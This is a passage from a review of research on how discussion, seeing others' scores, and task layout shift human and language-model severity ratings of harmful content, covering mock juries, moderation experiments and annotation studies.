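A similar experiment on Reddit had different results. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, randomly up-voted, down-voted or left alone 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, and recorded their scores four days later. An up-vote raised the final score of posts by about 11% but had no clear effect on comments. A down-vote lowered the final score by about 5% for posts and about 37% for comments, so people followed negative votes instead of correcting them.

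Part of this difference probably comes from how the sites order their content. Reddit moves items with low scores down the page, where fewer people see them, whereas the earlier site ordered comments by time. A false down-vote on Reddit could therefore hold back a comment's score even if it changed nobody's mind. The percentages are also imprecise, because a few very popular items strongly influence the averages.

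Neither experiment shows whether labellers who saw a harsh severity score would follow it or find it unfair and respond with an unusually mild one. The topic may also matter. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, false up-votes led to herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Many disputed model outputs concern politics and culture, but researchers do not know why herding varied by topic.

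Asking labellers whether seeing others' scores influences them would be a poor way to find out. Glenski and Weninger describe a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

### The mock juries

When people discuss their ratings, they hear each other's reasons as well as the numbers. The most useful experiment on how discussion changes severity ratings is from research on punitive damages, the money a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of any compensation. For *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), 3,048 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, formed 509 mock juries of about six. Each jury considered one of 15 personal injury cases. Jurors gave a punishment rating from 0 to 8 and an award in dollars. They first wrote down their own judgments in private, then had 30 minutes to reach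 a unanimous verdict.

The private judgments make the study useful because they allow a comparison between each jury and its statistical group, the median of its members' judgments before discussion. Any consistent difference must come from the discussion or the need to agree, not from who was on the jury.

On the punishment scale, the juries rated severe cases more harshly than their members had in private, and mild cases more leniently.

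| Cases | Private ratings | Jury verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Five most severe | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Five mildest | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| All 15 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The mean did not shift, but the gap between the severe and mild cases grew from 3.5 points to 4.0. In the equation for silent company, where $a$ is the strength of amplification and $b$ is a general shift, these figures give an $a$ of about 0.14 and a $b$ close to zero.

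The changes are modest. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, they would amount to 0.1 points for the severe cases and 0.15 for the mild ones. On the same scale, they are still three to five times the change that Wagner and colleagues found when friends believed they were viewing negative pictures together. This comparison is only a rough guide to size because the two studies measured different things.

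### The deliberation shift

Averages alone can make a jury look more extreme than its members when it has only adopted their median. In a severe case, where most jurors give high ratings, one or two very low ratings pull the mean below the median, so a jury that settled on the median would appear to have become harsher. Sunstein and colleagues also needed a measure that worked equally well for ratings and dollars, and ranks make both problems easier to handle.

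Their measure, the deliberation shift, places the verdict among the private scores. Six private scores and one verdict make seven values. If discussion has no effect and the jury adopts the view of its middle members, the verdict should come fourth, with three private scores below it and three above. The furthest it can move is three places, up to seventh or down to first. If the verdict comes in place $r$, counting from the lowest, the shift is

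$$D = \frac{r - 4}{3}$$

Suppose six jurors privately give ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. A verdict of 5 is higher than four of those ratings, so it comes fifth and the shift is one third. A verdict of 8 comes seventh and gives the maximum shift of 1, while a verdict of 0 comes first and gives −1. With whole-number ratings, a verdict will often equal one of the private scores. One way to handle this is to average the places the equal values share. A verdict of 4 would then share fourth and fifth place with the juror who gave a 4, so its place would be 4.5 and the shift would be one sixth.

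A labelling team could use the same method if its members record their scores before they talk. For a team with an even number of members $n$, the expected place is $n/2 + 1$ and the largest possible move is $n/2$ places, so in a team of four, a move of one place is half the maximum.

Because the deliberation shift is based on ranks, it understates very large changes. If the highest private award is $1 million, verdicts of $1.1 million and $50 million both give a shift of 1. The measure still shows in which direction discussion moved a verdict and how the verdict compares with the members' own scores.

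### Why dollar awards behaved differently

Sunstein and colleagues found that dollar awards rose sharply after discussion, with juries systematically awarding more than the median of their members' private awards. They call this a severity shift. In an earlier draft of the study, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman), they report that 21% of verdicts were at least as high as the highest private judgment on the jury. In the draft, small awards also fell after discussion, as low punishment ratings did, but the published version presents the systematic rise as the main finding for dollar awards.

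Some of the rise in average awards occurs because the dollar scale has no upper limit. An award of $50,000 can fall by at most $50,000, but it can rise by far more. Even if discussion raised as many awards as it lowered, a few enormous verdicts would raise the average. The punishment scale stops at 8, so a jury that starts at 5.1 can add at most 2.9 points.

The lack of an upper limit cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it would not by itself put verdicts above the jury's own median. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the increase above the median to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that in discussions about money, arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. For example, a juror can easily argue that a large company would not notice a small penalty, but an equally good reply is harder to think of.

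People also find it difficult to use dollars consistently. In an earlier experiment, which Schkade and colleagues describe in their draft, 899 people in Austin, Texas, judged 28 personal injury cases on one of three scales. Some rated from 0 to 6 how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was, some rated from 0 to 6 how severely to punish it, and the others chose a dollar award. The researchers drew random groups of 12 and took the median of each. One group's median predicted another's well on the rating scales but very poorly on the dollar scale, even though people evidently shared much the same moral view of the cases.

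Schkade and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people assign numbers to the loudness of tones. The answers vary widely unless the researchers supply a modulus, a reference point such as "call this tone 10". A dollar scale has no modulus, so two jurors who are equally outraged may write down $200,000 and $20 million. After discussion, juries' dollar awards were even more erratic than those of individuals.

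Harm scales almost always have a top and a bottom, so the punishment ratings are a better guide to labelling than the awards. The awards would be more relevant if labellers had to estimate the financial damage an output could cause or the number of people it could injure.

### Two explanations for polarization

The pattern in the punishment ratings is an example of group polarization, the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Schkade and colleagues give the example of people who favour gun control moderately before talking to one another and more strongly afterwards. A group can polarize even as its members come to agree more closely. If six labellers give an item 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 in private, and 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7 after a discussion, their scores are closer together, but their average has risen from 6 to about 6.7.

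One standard explanation is that people hear new arguments. Suppose there are six good reasons to call an output harmful and three to call it harmless. Each of three labellers has thought of two of the harmful reasons and one of the harmless ones, with no overlap. Before the discussion, each has one more reason to call the output harmful than harmless. After they share their reasons, that difference grows to three, and each may well give the output a higher score.

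The other explanation is that people compare themselves with the rest of the group. Someone who thinks of herself as taking racism seriously may give a post a 5 and then find that her colleagues gave it a 6. She moves up to 6 or 7 to remain at least as concerned as they are, even though she has learned nothing new about the post.

These explanations differ on whether seeing scores alone could polarize a team. It could if comparison is enough, but should not if new arguments are necessary. Schkade and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by David Myers in which exposure to other people's views, without any discussion, had a similar amplifying effect. Glenski and Weninger describe Wu and Huberman's comparison of two rating sites. Where users could see earlier ratings, opinions tended to be neutral or to form a polarized consensus, and new opinions often reinforced the earlier ones.

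The students in Zurich moved towards one another without obviously becoming more extreme, but people don't win admiration by giving a high estimate of the length of the Swiss border. Harm ratings involve values that people may want to display, so comparison could influence these ratings more. Both explanations may well be right, so a developer who wants to avoid polarization would have reason to hide the scores as well as prevent discussion.

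### Leniency in criminal juries

MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, combined earlier studies of mock juries in criminal cases and found that a faction favouring acquittal has more influence than an equally large faction favouring conviction. They then ran two experiments with four-person groups that began evenly split. Group polarization would not predict a shift in either direction in these groups, because they have no initial majority for discussion to strengthen.

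The first experiment showed that the effect was as large among members of the community as among college students. In the second, MacCoun and Kerr varied the standard of proof. Groups that could convict only if the evidence left no reasonable doubt tended towards acquittal. In groups that had to decide which side had the stronger evidence, neither faction had an advantage. The reasonable-doubt standard therefore seems to cause the leniency. Under that standard, jurors who favour conviction have to remove every doubt, so a juror who favours acquittal only has to raise one.

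The experiment also tested whether thinking up arguments was enough to shift people's preferences. Preferences shifted among participants who discussed the case, but not among those who instead privately wrote arguments for each verdict. This is consistent with both explanations of polarization, since people who work alone hear no new arguments and have no one to compare themselves with. It suggests that asking a labeller to write down arguments on both sides would carry less risk of a shift than a group discussion.

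The effect of discussion may depend on how labelling guidelines treat doubtful cases. If labellers must mark an output safe unless it clearly breaks a policy, discussion might make them more lenient, as it did the criminal juries. Discussion could make them stricter if the rule is to mark doubtful outputs unsafe. Nobody appears to have tested this on model outputs, but it would explain how discussion could raise harm ratings in one project and lower them in another.

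Evidence from real trials is more disputed. Several studies of actual juries found no leniency effect or the opposite effect. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argue that the way these studies coded their data hid some of the leniency. When they corrected three of the datasets, the effect reappeared, though weaker than in mock juries. They were defending their own earlier finding, so an independent re-analysis would be more convincing. But it is plausible, as they suggest, that the effect was weaker because evidence in real trials tends to be more one-sided than in the finely balanced cases researchers choose for experiments.

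Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, summarize laboratory research in which juries that began with a majority of two thirds or more usually adopted the majority's verdict, while those without one generally acquitted or failed to agree. Labelling teams would probably behave similarly, so a team of six that starts split five to one is likely to reach the same result as a majority vote. Discussion is more likely to change the result on items that split the team evenly, which are also the items developers are most likely to send for discussion.

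Discussion can also make people's judgments depend on things that should not matter. In *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation* (MacCoun, 1990), the defendant's physical attractiveness affected mock jurors' judgments only after they had deliberated, when they moved towards acquitting an attractive defendant. Letting jurors discuss the evidence before formal deliberation can also bias their verdicts, according to research by Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung that Palo Alto University summarizes in *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*. By analogy, labellers who chat about an item over lunch may influence one another before they score it.

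### From juries to labelling teams

The punishment study is large and has a good comparison group, but each jury judged only one case, whereas labellers may rate hundreds of items with the same colleagues. Over time, each discussion could matter less if the labellers come to understand the scale in the same way, or more if they adopt the habits of one persuasive member.

The juries also had to be unanimous, so their verdicts reflect both discussion and pressure to agree. A unanimous 6 does not show whether every juror came to think 6 was right or some gave in to finish on time. Individual preferences also moved in the criminal experiments, which is some evidence that jurors changed their minds. Labellers who discuss an item and then score it separately should be under less pressure to agree, so their scores may shift less than the juries' verdicts did. Experiments with groups that moderate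 online content are closer to this situation.

The jurors were also rating how severely to punish a defendant who had injured someone, rather than how harmful something was, so anger and blame were bound to affect their ratings. A labeller who reads a model's instructions for making a weapon has no defendant to punish and usually no victim to picture. The outward shift could be smaller for such material, but similar for hateful or abusive text, which is more likely to make labellers angry.

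The study also does not show whether the juries' judgments were better or worse than the private ones, because none of the cases has a correct punishment rating. Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that discussion may have improved the awards. A team that raises an output's rating from 5.1 to 5.3 may have noticed a real danger that its members had missed individually, or its members may simply have encouraged one another.

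Exxon supported the research financially, though Schkade and colleagues write that the company bears no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. An oil company stands to benefit from evidence that juries' punitive awards are excessive and unpredictable, so independent replication is particularly important for the findings about dollar awards. The findings about punishment ratings were less obviously useful to Exxon, since the ratings rose for some cases and fell for others. They also fit the group polarization that psychologists had already found in other settings.

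## Experiments on moderating harmful content alone and in groups

No published study appears to have randomly assigned labellers to work alone or in groups, given everyone the same harmful model outputs and compared their severity scores. The closest experiment used violent and offensive images, recorded categories instead of severity scores, and paid people in groups for understanding one another's labels.

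### A labelling game with violent images

Douglas Guilbeault and Damon Centola began by criticizing platforms for often making people classify content alone. In *Content Moderation*, the Network Dynamics Group's summary of the project, they argue that this entrenches biases and ignores how people define categories in daily life by using them with one another.

*Structural Synchronization in the Classification of Controversial Content* (2025) describes an experiment comparing people who classified images alone with people who did so in networks. All 620 participants had worked as content moderators. About half were Democrats and a fifth Republicans, according to Reissman's University of Pennsylvania news article, *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree on Controversial Content*. The images ranged from bullying and domestic violence to armed conflict and terrorism. The researchers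 told participants that the images came from Facebook posts and that Facebook wanted help deciding which to remove. They randomly assigned each person to work alone or in a network of 50. There were eight networks, so if all were full, about 400 people worked in networks and 220 alone.

Each round in a network had five steps:

1. The researchers paired everyone at random and made one partner the speaker and the other the hearer.
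2. The speaker saw three randomly chosen images, one of them highlighted.
3. The speaker had 30 seconds to give the highlighted image a violation tag or mark it "Do Not Remove".
4. The hearer saw the speaker's choice and tried to work out which image it referred to.
5. If the hearer was right, the pair earned money. If not, both partners lost money.

Everyone then got a new partner. Participants did not learn what other pairs had decided, so any agreement across a network had to spread from pair to pair. The game does not match any single level of contact between raters, because partners exchanged tags but could not argue about them.

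People who worked alone reached only 38% agreement about which images should stay on Facebook, while the networks were close to unanimous. Democrats and Republicans working alone agreed on about 30% of the images. The networks narrowed the partisan gap by 23 percentage points, and by the end the two parties agreed on most classifications.

These figures probably do not all measure the same thing. If a network is almost unanimous, its Democrats and Republicans must agree on almost every image, so agreement would have risen from 30% by far more than 23 points. The direction of the result is clear, but the 23 points are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined the gap.

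### Why the networks agreed

Unlike the people who worked alone, people in networks had contact with others, received feedback after every round, and had a financial reason to use tags that others would understand. Reissman does not report how the researchers paid the people who worked alone, but those people had no partner to match. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole game but cannot show how much of the agreement came from contact with other people.

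The reward could produce agreement even if nobody changed their mind about an image. Suppose that 40% of people would call an image "terrorism", 30% "armed conflict" and 30% "graphic violence". Two people chosen at random would agree with probability

$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$$

Now suppose that a tag works only when both partners would have used it, and that people use a tag more when it works. If $p_i$ is the share of people using tag $i$, a simple rule for its share in the next round is

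$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^2}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

Over four rounds, the share for "terrorism" rises from 40% to 47%, 61%, 83% and then 98%, because it was slightly more common at the start. This process is much simpler than the real game, but it shows how a small initial lead can become near-unanimity without anyone learning more about the image.

Guilbeault and Centola give good reason to think that such agreement is not arbitrary. Under their hypothesis, structural synchronization, interaction filters out individual differences and separate networks end up with very similar classifications. If each network had simply settled on whatever its first few speakers said, different networks should have chosen different tags. The networks' similar results suggest that something common to their members, or to the images, guided the choice.

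However, the example above would also produce similar results in separate networks. In a group of 50, the tag that most people initially favour will usually start with a lead, so it will usually win. If that tag reflects a prejudice many moderators share, every network will probably adopt the prejudice. A small labelling team would be less predictable, because in a group of four the less popular tag can easily start with two supporters.

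The game also rewards people for telling images apart, which is different from judging whether they break a rule. Suppose a speaker thinks all three images are acceptable. "Do Not Remove" would be honest, but it would leave the hearer with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. If the highlighted image shows two boys wrestling and the others show a parade and a parked tank, a tag such as "bullying" is much more likely to earn the money. Conversely, a speaker who sees two bombings and a shouting match may mark the shouting match "Do Not Remove" because that singles it out, even if she thinks it breaks a rule.

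How often this happened depends on which images appeared together. Random selection would have put each image beside many different ones, so some of these distortions may have cancelled out. A labeller who reads one model output at a time doesn't have this incentive, so developers should be cautious about copying the game.

Centola says that structured interaction can improve accuracy as well as agreement, but the results in Reissman's article support only the claim about agreement. To measure accuracy, the researchers would need a standard for correct classification that did not depend on the networks, such as judgments by policy specialists who had not taken part. Even specialists might disagree about the most controversial images.

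A tag also gives little information about severity. Two people can tag an image "terrorism" even if one thinks it is mildly upsetting and the other thinks it could inspire an attack. The results therefore cannot show whether judgments shifted on average or became more or less extreme. They also cannot show whether networks removed more images than people working alone, because a network could agree perfectly to remove everything or to leave everything up.

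A third group would make the experiment easier to interpret. Its members would work alone but earn money for choosing the tag they expected most other people to choose. If their agreement rose nearly as much as in the networks, the incentive would explain most of the result. If it stayed near 38%, feedback from partners would be the more likely cause.

People in the networks felt better about the task and reported less emotional stress than people working alone. This fits social buffering, but the partners met only through the game, so they lacked the comfort of a friend in the same room. The game may also have been more enjoyable than classifying images in silence. Winning money improves most people's mood too, and pairs would have won more often as their network converged. The result is still encouraging for people who manage moderators, because the images were unpleasant and the participants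 had done similar work before. It does not show that seating two labellers next to each other would have the same benefit.

Facebook funded the research through an award for work on content moderation but took no part in the design, data collection or analysis. Platforms have an interest in methods that make moderators agree, so an independent replication would help, as it would for the mock juries that Exxon paid for.

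### Whether the same group would decide the same way again

A team whose members agree on every item is still unreliable if they would reach different decisions a month later. This is hard to test because members who remember each other may repeat their earlier decisions to avoid seeming inconsistent, or may defer to whoever won the last argument.

In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021), participants deliberated online under pseudonyms, and the researchers changed the names that collaborators saw. The same people could then meet again over a similar case without realizing that they had already worked together. This removes the most obvious reason for a jury to copy its earlier decision, although participants could still remember the earlier case, and someone with a very distinctive writing style might be recognized.

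Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals, although they had expected early remarks to send juries in different directions on similar cases. According to a JD Supra post for trial lawyers, 1,403 people took part in 259 online trials, and groups repeated their earlier decision about 63% of the time. Statistical groups, which combined individual decisions without discussion, did so about 46% of the time. That is roughly what coin tosses would produce if the decisions were yes or no.

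The low figure for statistical groups is surprising, because combining judgments usually makes them more reliable. Voting can have the opposite effect when a group is evenly divided. A juror who votes to remove a post with probability $p$ will vote the same way on two similar posts with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Suppose three jurors vote to remove a kind of post with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. They repeat their own votes 68%, 50% and 68% of the time, or 62% on average. But the majority repeats its verdict only 50% of the time, because it is equally likely to favour removing or keeping the post. The first and third jurors have fairly stable but opposing opinions, so the undecided juror usually casts the deciding vote.

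Discussion could make such a group more consistent by changing what its members believe when they meet again. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the consistency to group polarization, in which the initial majority's opinion strengthens and the group forms a consensus. Suppose the three jurors first vote for removal, and the discussion raises their probabilities of voting that way to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. The jury will then vote to remove a similar post 80% of the time. If the jurors had first voted to keep the post and moved equally far in the other direction, they would vote to keep the next one 80% of the time. The jury would be much more consistent in either case, but which policy it followed would depend on how its first vote happened to go.

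That mechanism is only one possible explanation of the result, but it matters for labelling. If a developer gives the same team similar items twice, consistent answers may show only that the team has become attached to its first decision, not that it has understood the guidelines. Giving the items to several separate teams, as Guilbeault and Centola did with their eight networks, would be a better check. If every team reaches the same verdict, early discussions within any one team are less likely to be the reason.

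The JD Supra post takes a more favourable view. It describes people as more consistent in groups than alone and attributes the consistency to discussion removing less trustworthy extremes. The summary by Hu and colleagues supports neither point, because they found juries and individuals equally consistent and describe opinions hardening. Losing a few unusual opinions also does not make a verdict moderate, since a group can polarize as its members converge.

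Discussion still has an advantage when a developer can have only one group label each item, because a verdict that the group would repeat 63% of the time is more useful than one it would repeat 46% of the time. But an unstable vote often means that people are evenly divided over an item, and a stable verdict after discussion can hide that division.

### When discussion changes the scale

Annotators who meet to discuss hard cases may decide that the scale is the problem. This happened in work on anti-autistic language described by Rizvi (2025) in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California San Diego. Annotators first labelled sentences independently over several rounds. In the fourth round, they used three methods: choosing a label from a fixed scale, answering questions from which an algorithm calculated a score,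 and comparing sentences.

The annotators then met for a design session and repeated versions of all three tasks together, including putting sentences in order. They simplified the labelling scheme they had used alone, which changed the answers available to them. Earlier experiments in this field had instead kept the scale fixed and observed how people's answers changed.

A simpler scale can make a team look more consistent even if no one's opinion changes. Suppose two labellers use a scale from 0 to 3 and always differ by one point, so they never agree. If the team merges 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, the pairs 0–1 and 2–3 count as agreement, and only 1–2 remains a disagreement. If the three pairs are equally common, agreement rises from zero to two thirds.

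To allow for this, Rizvi converted all the labels to "ableist" or "not ableist" before comparing agreement across the schemes and methods. That makes the comparison fairer, but it ignores any distinction a finer scale makes between mild and severe cases.

Some of the annotators' disagreement may have come from inconsistent labelling rather than different values. In a preliminary study, Rizvi also measured how often annotators agreed with themselves when they labelled the same material again, and the scores showed how difficult the task was. An annotator who changes her answer from one day to the next might disagree with a colleague one day and agree the next. A group might reasonably drop distinctions that none of its members can make reliably, but it might also drop a useful distinction because arguing about it is tiresome.

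The design cannot show which of these happened. One annotation team held a single group session after the independent rounds, so the annotators had more practice by the time they worked together. They might also have asked for fewer labels in a private questionnaire. The work is best read as an example of something that discussion can change and that comparing average scores would not detect. The annotators' understanding of a particular community is also especially important in this area, so the same preference for simplicity may not appear with, say, instructions for making explosives.

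### Guidelines from discussion for people working alone

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, used group discussion to write guidelines rather than to reach a joint rating. Other people then followed the guidelines when rating alone. These raters never met the people who had the discussion or saw their scores, so they had no colleague to impress or defer to.

Chen and Zhang wanted to use discussion only where it might help. They distinguished ambiguity, where an individual is unsure how to rate an item, from disagreement, where people give clearly different answers. An ordinary score does not separate the two, because someone who gives a comment a 4 may be certain of that score or may think anything from 2 to 6 would be reasonable.

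They therefore asked raters for a range of acceptable scores. If rater $i$ gives a range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the ambiguity of an item with $n$ raters is the average width of the ranges:

$$M_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-l_i)$$

Disagreement depends on how far the ranges overlap. Wide ranges overlap more often by chance, so the measure has to correct for width. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of rater $i$'s range that lies inside rater $j$'s. On a scale of length 1, Chen and Zhang take rater $j$'s width as the overlap to expect by chance, which gives

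$$M_d = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \ne i}\left[O_{ij}-(u_j-l_j)\right]$$

Suppose one rater gives a comment a range from 0.2 to 0.4 and another gives it 0.3 to 0.7. Half of the narrower range lies inside the wider one, and a quarter of the wider range lies inside the narrower one. Ambiguity is 0.3 and disagreement is −0.075, which means the raters agree slightly more than chance. If the ranges are instead 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 1, ambiguity is still 0.3 because the raters are just as sure of their ratings, but disagreement rises to 0.3 because their ranges don't overlap.

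Chen and Zhang propose adding context, such as the post that a comment was replying to, when an item's ambiguity score is high, and sending the item to a small group for discussion when its disagreement score is high. They check for ambiguity first because earlier research suggested that discussion can fail when people lack the context to understand an item.

The researchers tested the two remedies on 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, rated for toxicity, and 50 pairs of words, rated for similarity. One comment was "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol.", which reasonable people could call rude, friendly or both. In each discussion, two or three online workers rated an item separately, then saw one another's rating ranges and talked in a live chat. Nobody could leave the chat until someone had proposed a guideline to help future raters with similar cases.

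Forty people took part in the discussions, four for each set of ten items. The researchers removed near-duplicate proposals and reworded some of the rest, leaving five new guidelines for toxicity. One excluded statements about policies rather than people, and another classed demeaning or condescending statements as likely to be toxic. New workers then rated the comments alone, 25 with no help, 25 with added context and 25 with the new guidelines.

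The table gives the results for the tenth of items that began with the most ambiguity or disagreement, and for all items together.

| Remedy | Most affected comments | Most affected word pairs | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | Ambiguity down 25.7% | Ambiguity down 21.4% | Less ambiguity, with no reliable change in disagreement |
| Guidelines from discussion | Disagreement down 11.2% | Disagreement down 22.2% | No reliable change in either |

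The guidelines helped with the most disputed items, but average disagreement across the whole set rose slightly. Chen and Zhang suggest that some guidelines were too narrow and others too vague. A rule about policies is irrelevant to most insults, and people who disagree about whether a remark is toxic can also disagree about whether it is condescending. The smaller improvement for comments may mean that disagreements about toxicity are harder to settle than those about words.

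The most disputed tenth contained only five comments, each with about five ratings in each version of the task. In a sample that small, some comments will look unusually contentious by chance, and a new group of raters would probably disagree less about them even without new guidelines. This regression to the mean would also fit the lack of an overall improvement, since raters should disagree more the second time about comments that looked unusually uncontroversial at first.

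The added-context version provides a partial check, because it also used new raters. Disagreement on the same five comments did not fall reliably there, so regression to the mean is probably not the whole explanation. But context may also create disagreement. Across all the comments, average disagreement was 3.54% higher with context, though this difference was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. If context raised disagreement while regression to the mean lowered it, the two effects could have offset each other. Giving new raters the original task with no help would have been a cleaner comparison.

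Chen and Zhang also used their existing data to simulate giving each item the remedy that matched its problem. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but again not by a statistically reliable amount. At most a fifth of the items received any remedy, so a large average change was unlikely. The simulation supports targeting discussions at disputed items more as a sensible way to save money than as a proven way to improve a dataset.

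The discussions were also brief. Workers completed ten discussions and ten separate ratings in an hour, or about three minutes each if they divided the time evenly. Longer, more careful discussions might have produced clearer rules, but they might also have given persuasive members more time to influence the result.

As with the image game, lower disagreement does not show whether the ratings became harsher. The rule about policies should lower some toxicity scores and the rule about condescension should raise others, so their effect on the average would depend on which kinds of comments were common in the dataset.

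A group's leanings can spread further through a guideline than through a joint rating, because the rating affects one item, while a guideline written in the same polarized discussion may affect thousands of items and people who never heard the argument. The developer can at least read the guideline before using it, ask separate groups whether they would accept it, and test it on a sample with and without the new wording.

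## Experiments on question order, framing and instructions

The guidelines that Chen and Zhang collected from discussions were meant to change how people rated alone. Individual ratings may also depend on other features of the task, such as the number of questions on a screen, their order, whose reaction they ask about, and what the labeller sees beside the item. Displays that blur or soften content also change the task, but mainly to reduce distress. In the experiments below, people rated without colleagues or access to anyone else's scores. The results show how far scores can move without influence from other people, which helps in judging whether the effect of such influence is large or small.

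### Five layouts for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts of the labelling task and gave everyone the same definitions and examples. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

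| Layout | Labels of "offensive language" | Labels of "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

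The layout of the questions changed the share of tweets labelled offensive by up to 7.4 percentage points and the share labelled hateful by up to 6.7. Labellers who saw both questions on one screen gave the fewest labels of each kind. They could tick one box and move on, so some may have stopped at the first label that seemed good enough. When labellers went through all their tweets twice, once for each question, each label was more common if its question came first. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the labels in the second pass.

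The effect of the order of the two screens for a single tweet is less certain. Hate speech labels fell by 1.4 points when the hate speech question came second. Kern and colleagues report a *t* statistic of 5.93 for this difference, which would be very strong evidence, but treating all of the roughly 18,000 labels as independent gives a *t* of only about 2, and accounting for the many labels from each person would normally lower it further.

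An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarize, found a larger order effect. Labellers marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share they called offensive hardly depended on the order. They called more tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen than when they were on separate screens, but the later experiment found the opposite. Developers can't apply a standard correction for layout if its effect can change direction.

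Yes-or-no labels can't show whether judgments became more extreme. They also can't separate a change in how bad the tweets seemed from a change in how bad a tweet had to be before people said yes. If perceived severity follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1, and people say yes above a threshold $t$, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi(\mu - t)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rise in offensive labels from 51.6% to 59.0% fits an increase of 0.19 in $\mu$ or a drop of 0.19 in $t$ equally well. The second seems more likely here, since the tweets and definitions stayed the same, but the data cannot confirm it.

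Kern and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model widely used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. They then tested the models on the combined labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases, ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. Models trained on the single-screen labels did worst on offensive language. Models did no better when tested on labels from the same layout they were trained on, so they do not seem to have learned much that was specific to one layout.

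### The previous item

The order of items can matter as well as the order of questions. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for correlations between successive annotations in three crowdsourced datasets. They found that a low-quality item could push the next score either up or down. A labeller who has just read a death threat might find an ordinary insult mild by comparison, or might still be upset and rate it more harshly.

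A simple way to write this is

$$s_t = v_t + \lambda(v_{t-1} - \bar{v})$$

where $v_t$ is the score an item would get on its own, $\bar{v}$ is the average of those scores, and $\lambda$ is the influence of the previous item. With $\lambda = -0.2$, an item that follows one 3 points above average loses 0.6 points. If each labeller gets a different random order, these errors mostly cancel in an item's average, though they still add to the spread of its scores. If everyone sees the same order, the insult after the death threat gets a biased score from every labeller, and their agreement makes the bias harder to notice.

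### Language models as labellers

Task design can change labels even when the labeller is a language model. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the two questions were asked together, which came first, whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence.

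Repeated runs of the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of that range came from differences between models, but the design also affected the labels. Showing six tweets at once lowered the share of offensive labels by an average of 5.9 points, and asking for confidence raised it by 2.3. A person or model that labels consistently under one design may therefore give different answers under another.

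Reiter and colleagues compared the models with the people in the five-layout experiment. Across layouts, the human label rates had a standard deviation of 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. The models' rates varied more, with standard deviations of 4.6 and 5.1 without the confidence question. The designs were not identical, and some of the human variation is probably chance because each layout had different people.

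The effects also did not reliably go in the same direction for models as for people. Putting both questions together lowered people's offensive labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' by 2.7 when the offensive language question came first. Showing six tweets at once raised hate speech labels in three models and lowered them in four. Developers will therefore have to test a new form on people to know how it will affect their labellers.

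### Recalling lived experience first

In *Activating the Annotator*, the researchers tried to change what labellers had in mind before they began. They wrote 30 posts about immigration, religion and gender that contained no slurs and could pass as ordinary opinion. One was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." People in the main version went through four steps:

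1. They described their connection to the topic and read a short account of a local dispute, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants.
2. A language model asked them about their own experiences, usually over five turns.
3. The model turned their answers into a first-person narrative, which they could reopen while rating.
4. They rated ten posts from 1 ("not harmful") to 5 ("clearly harmful") and explained each rating in at least 50 words.

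The control version left out the dispute, the conversation and the narrative, and asked about people's connection to the topic only after they had rated the posts. The researchers do not report randomly assigning people to the versions, so the two groups may have differed beforehand.

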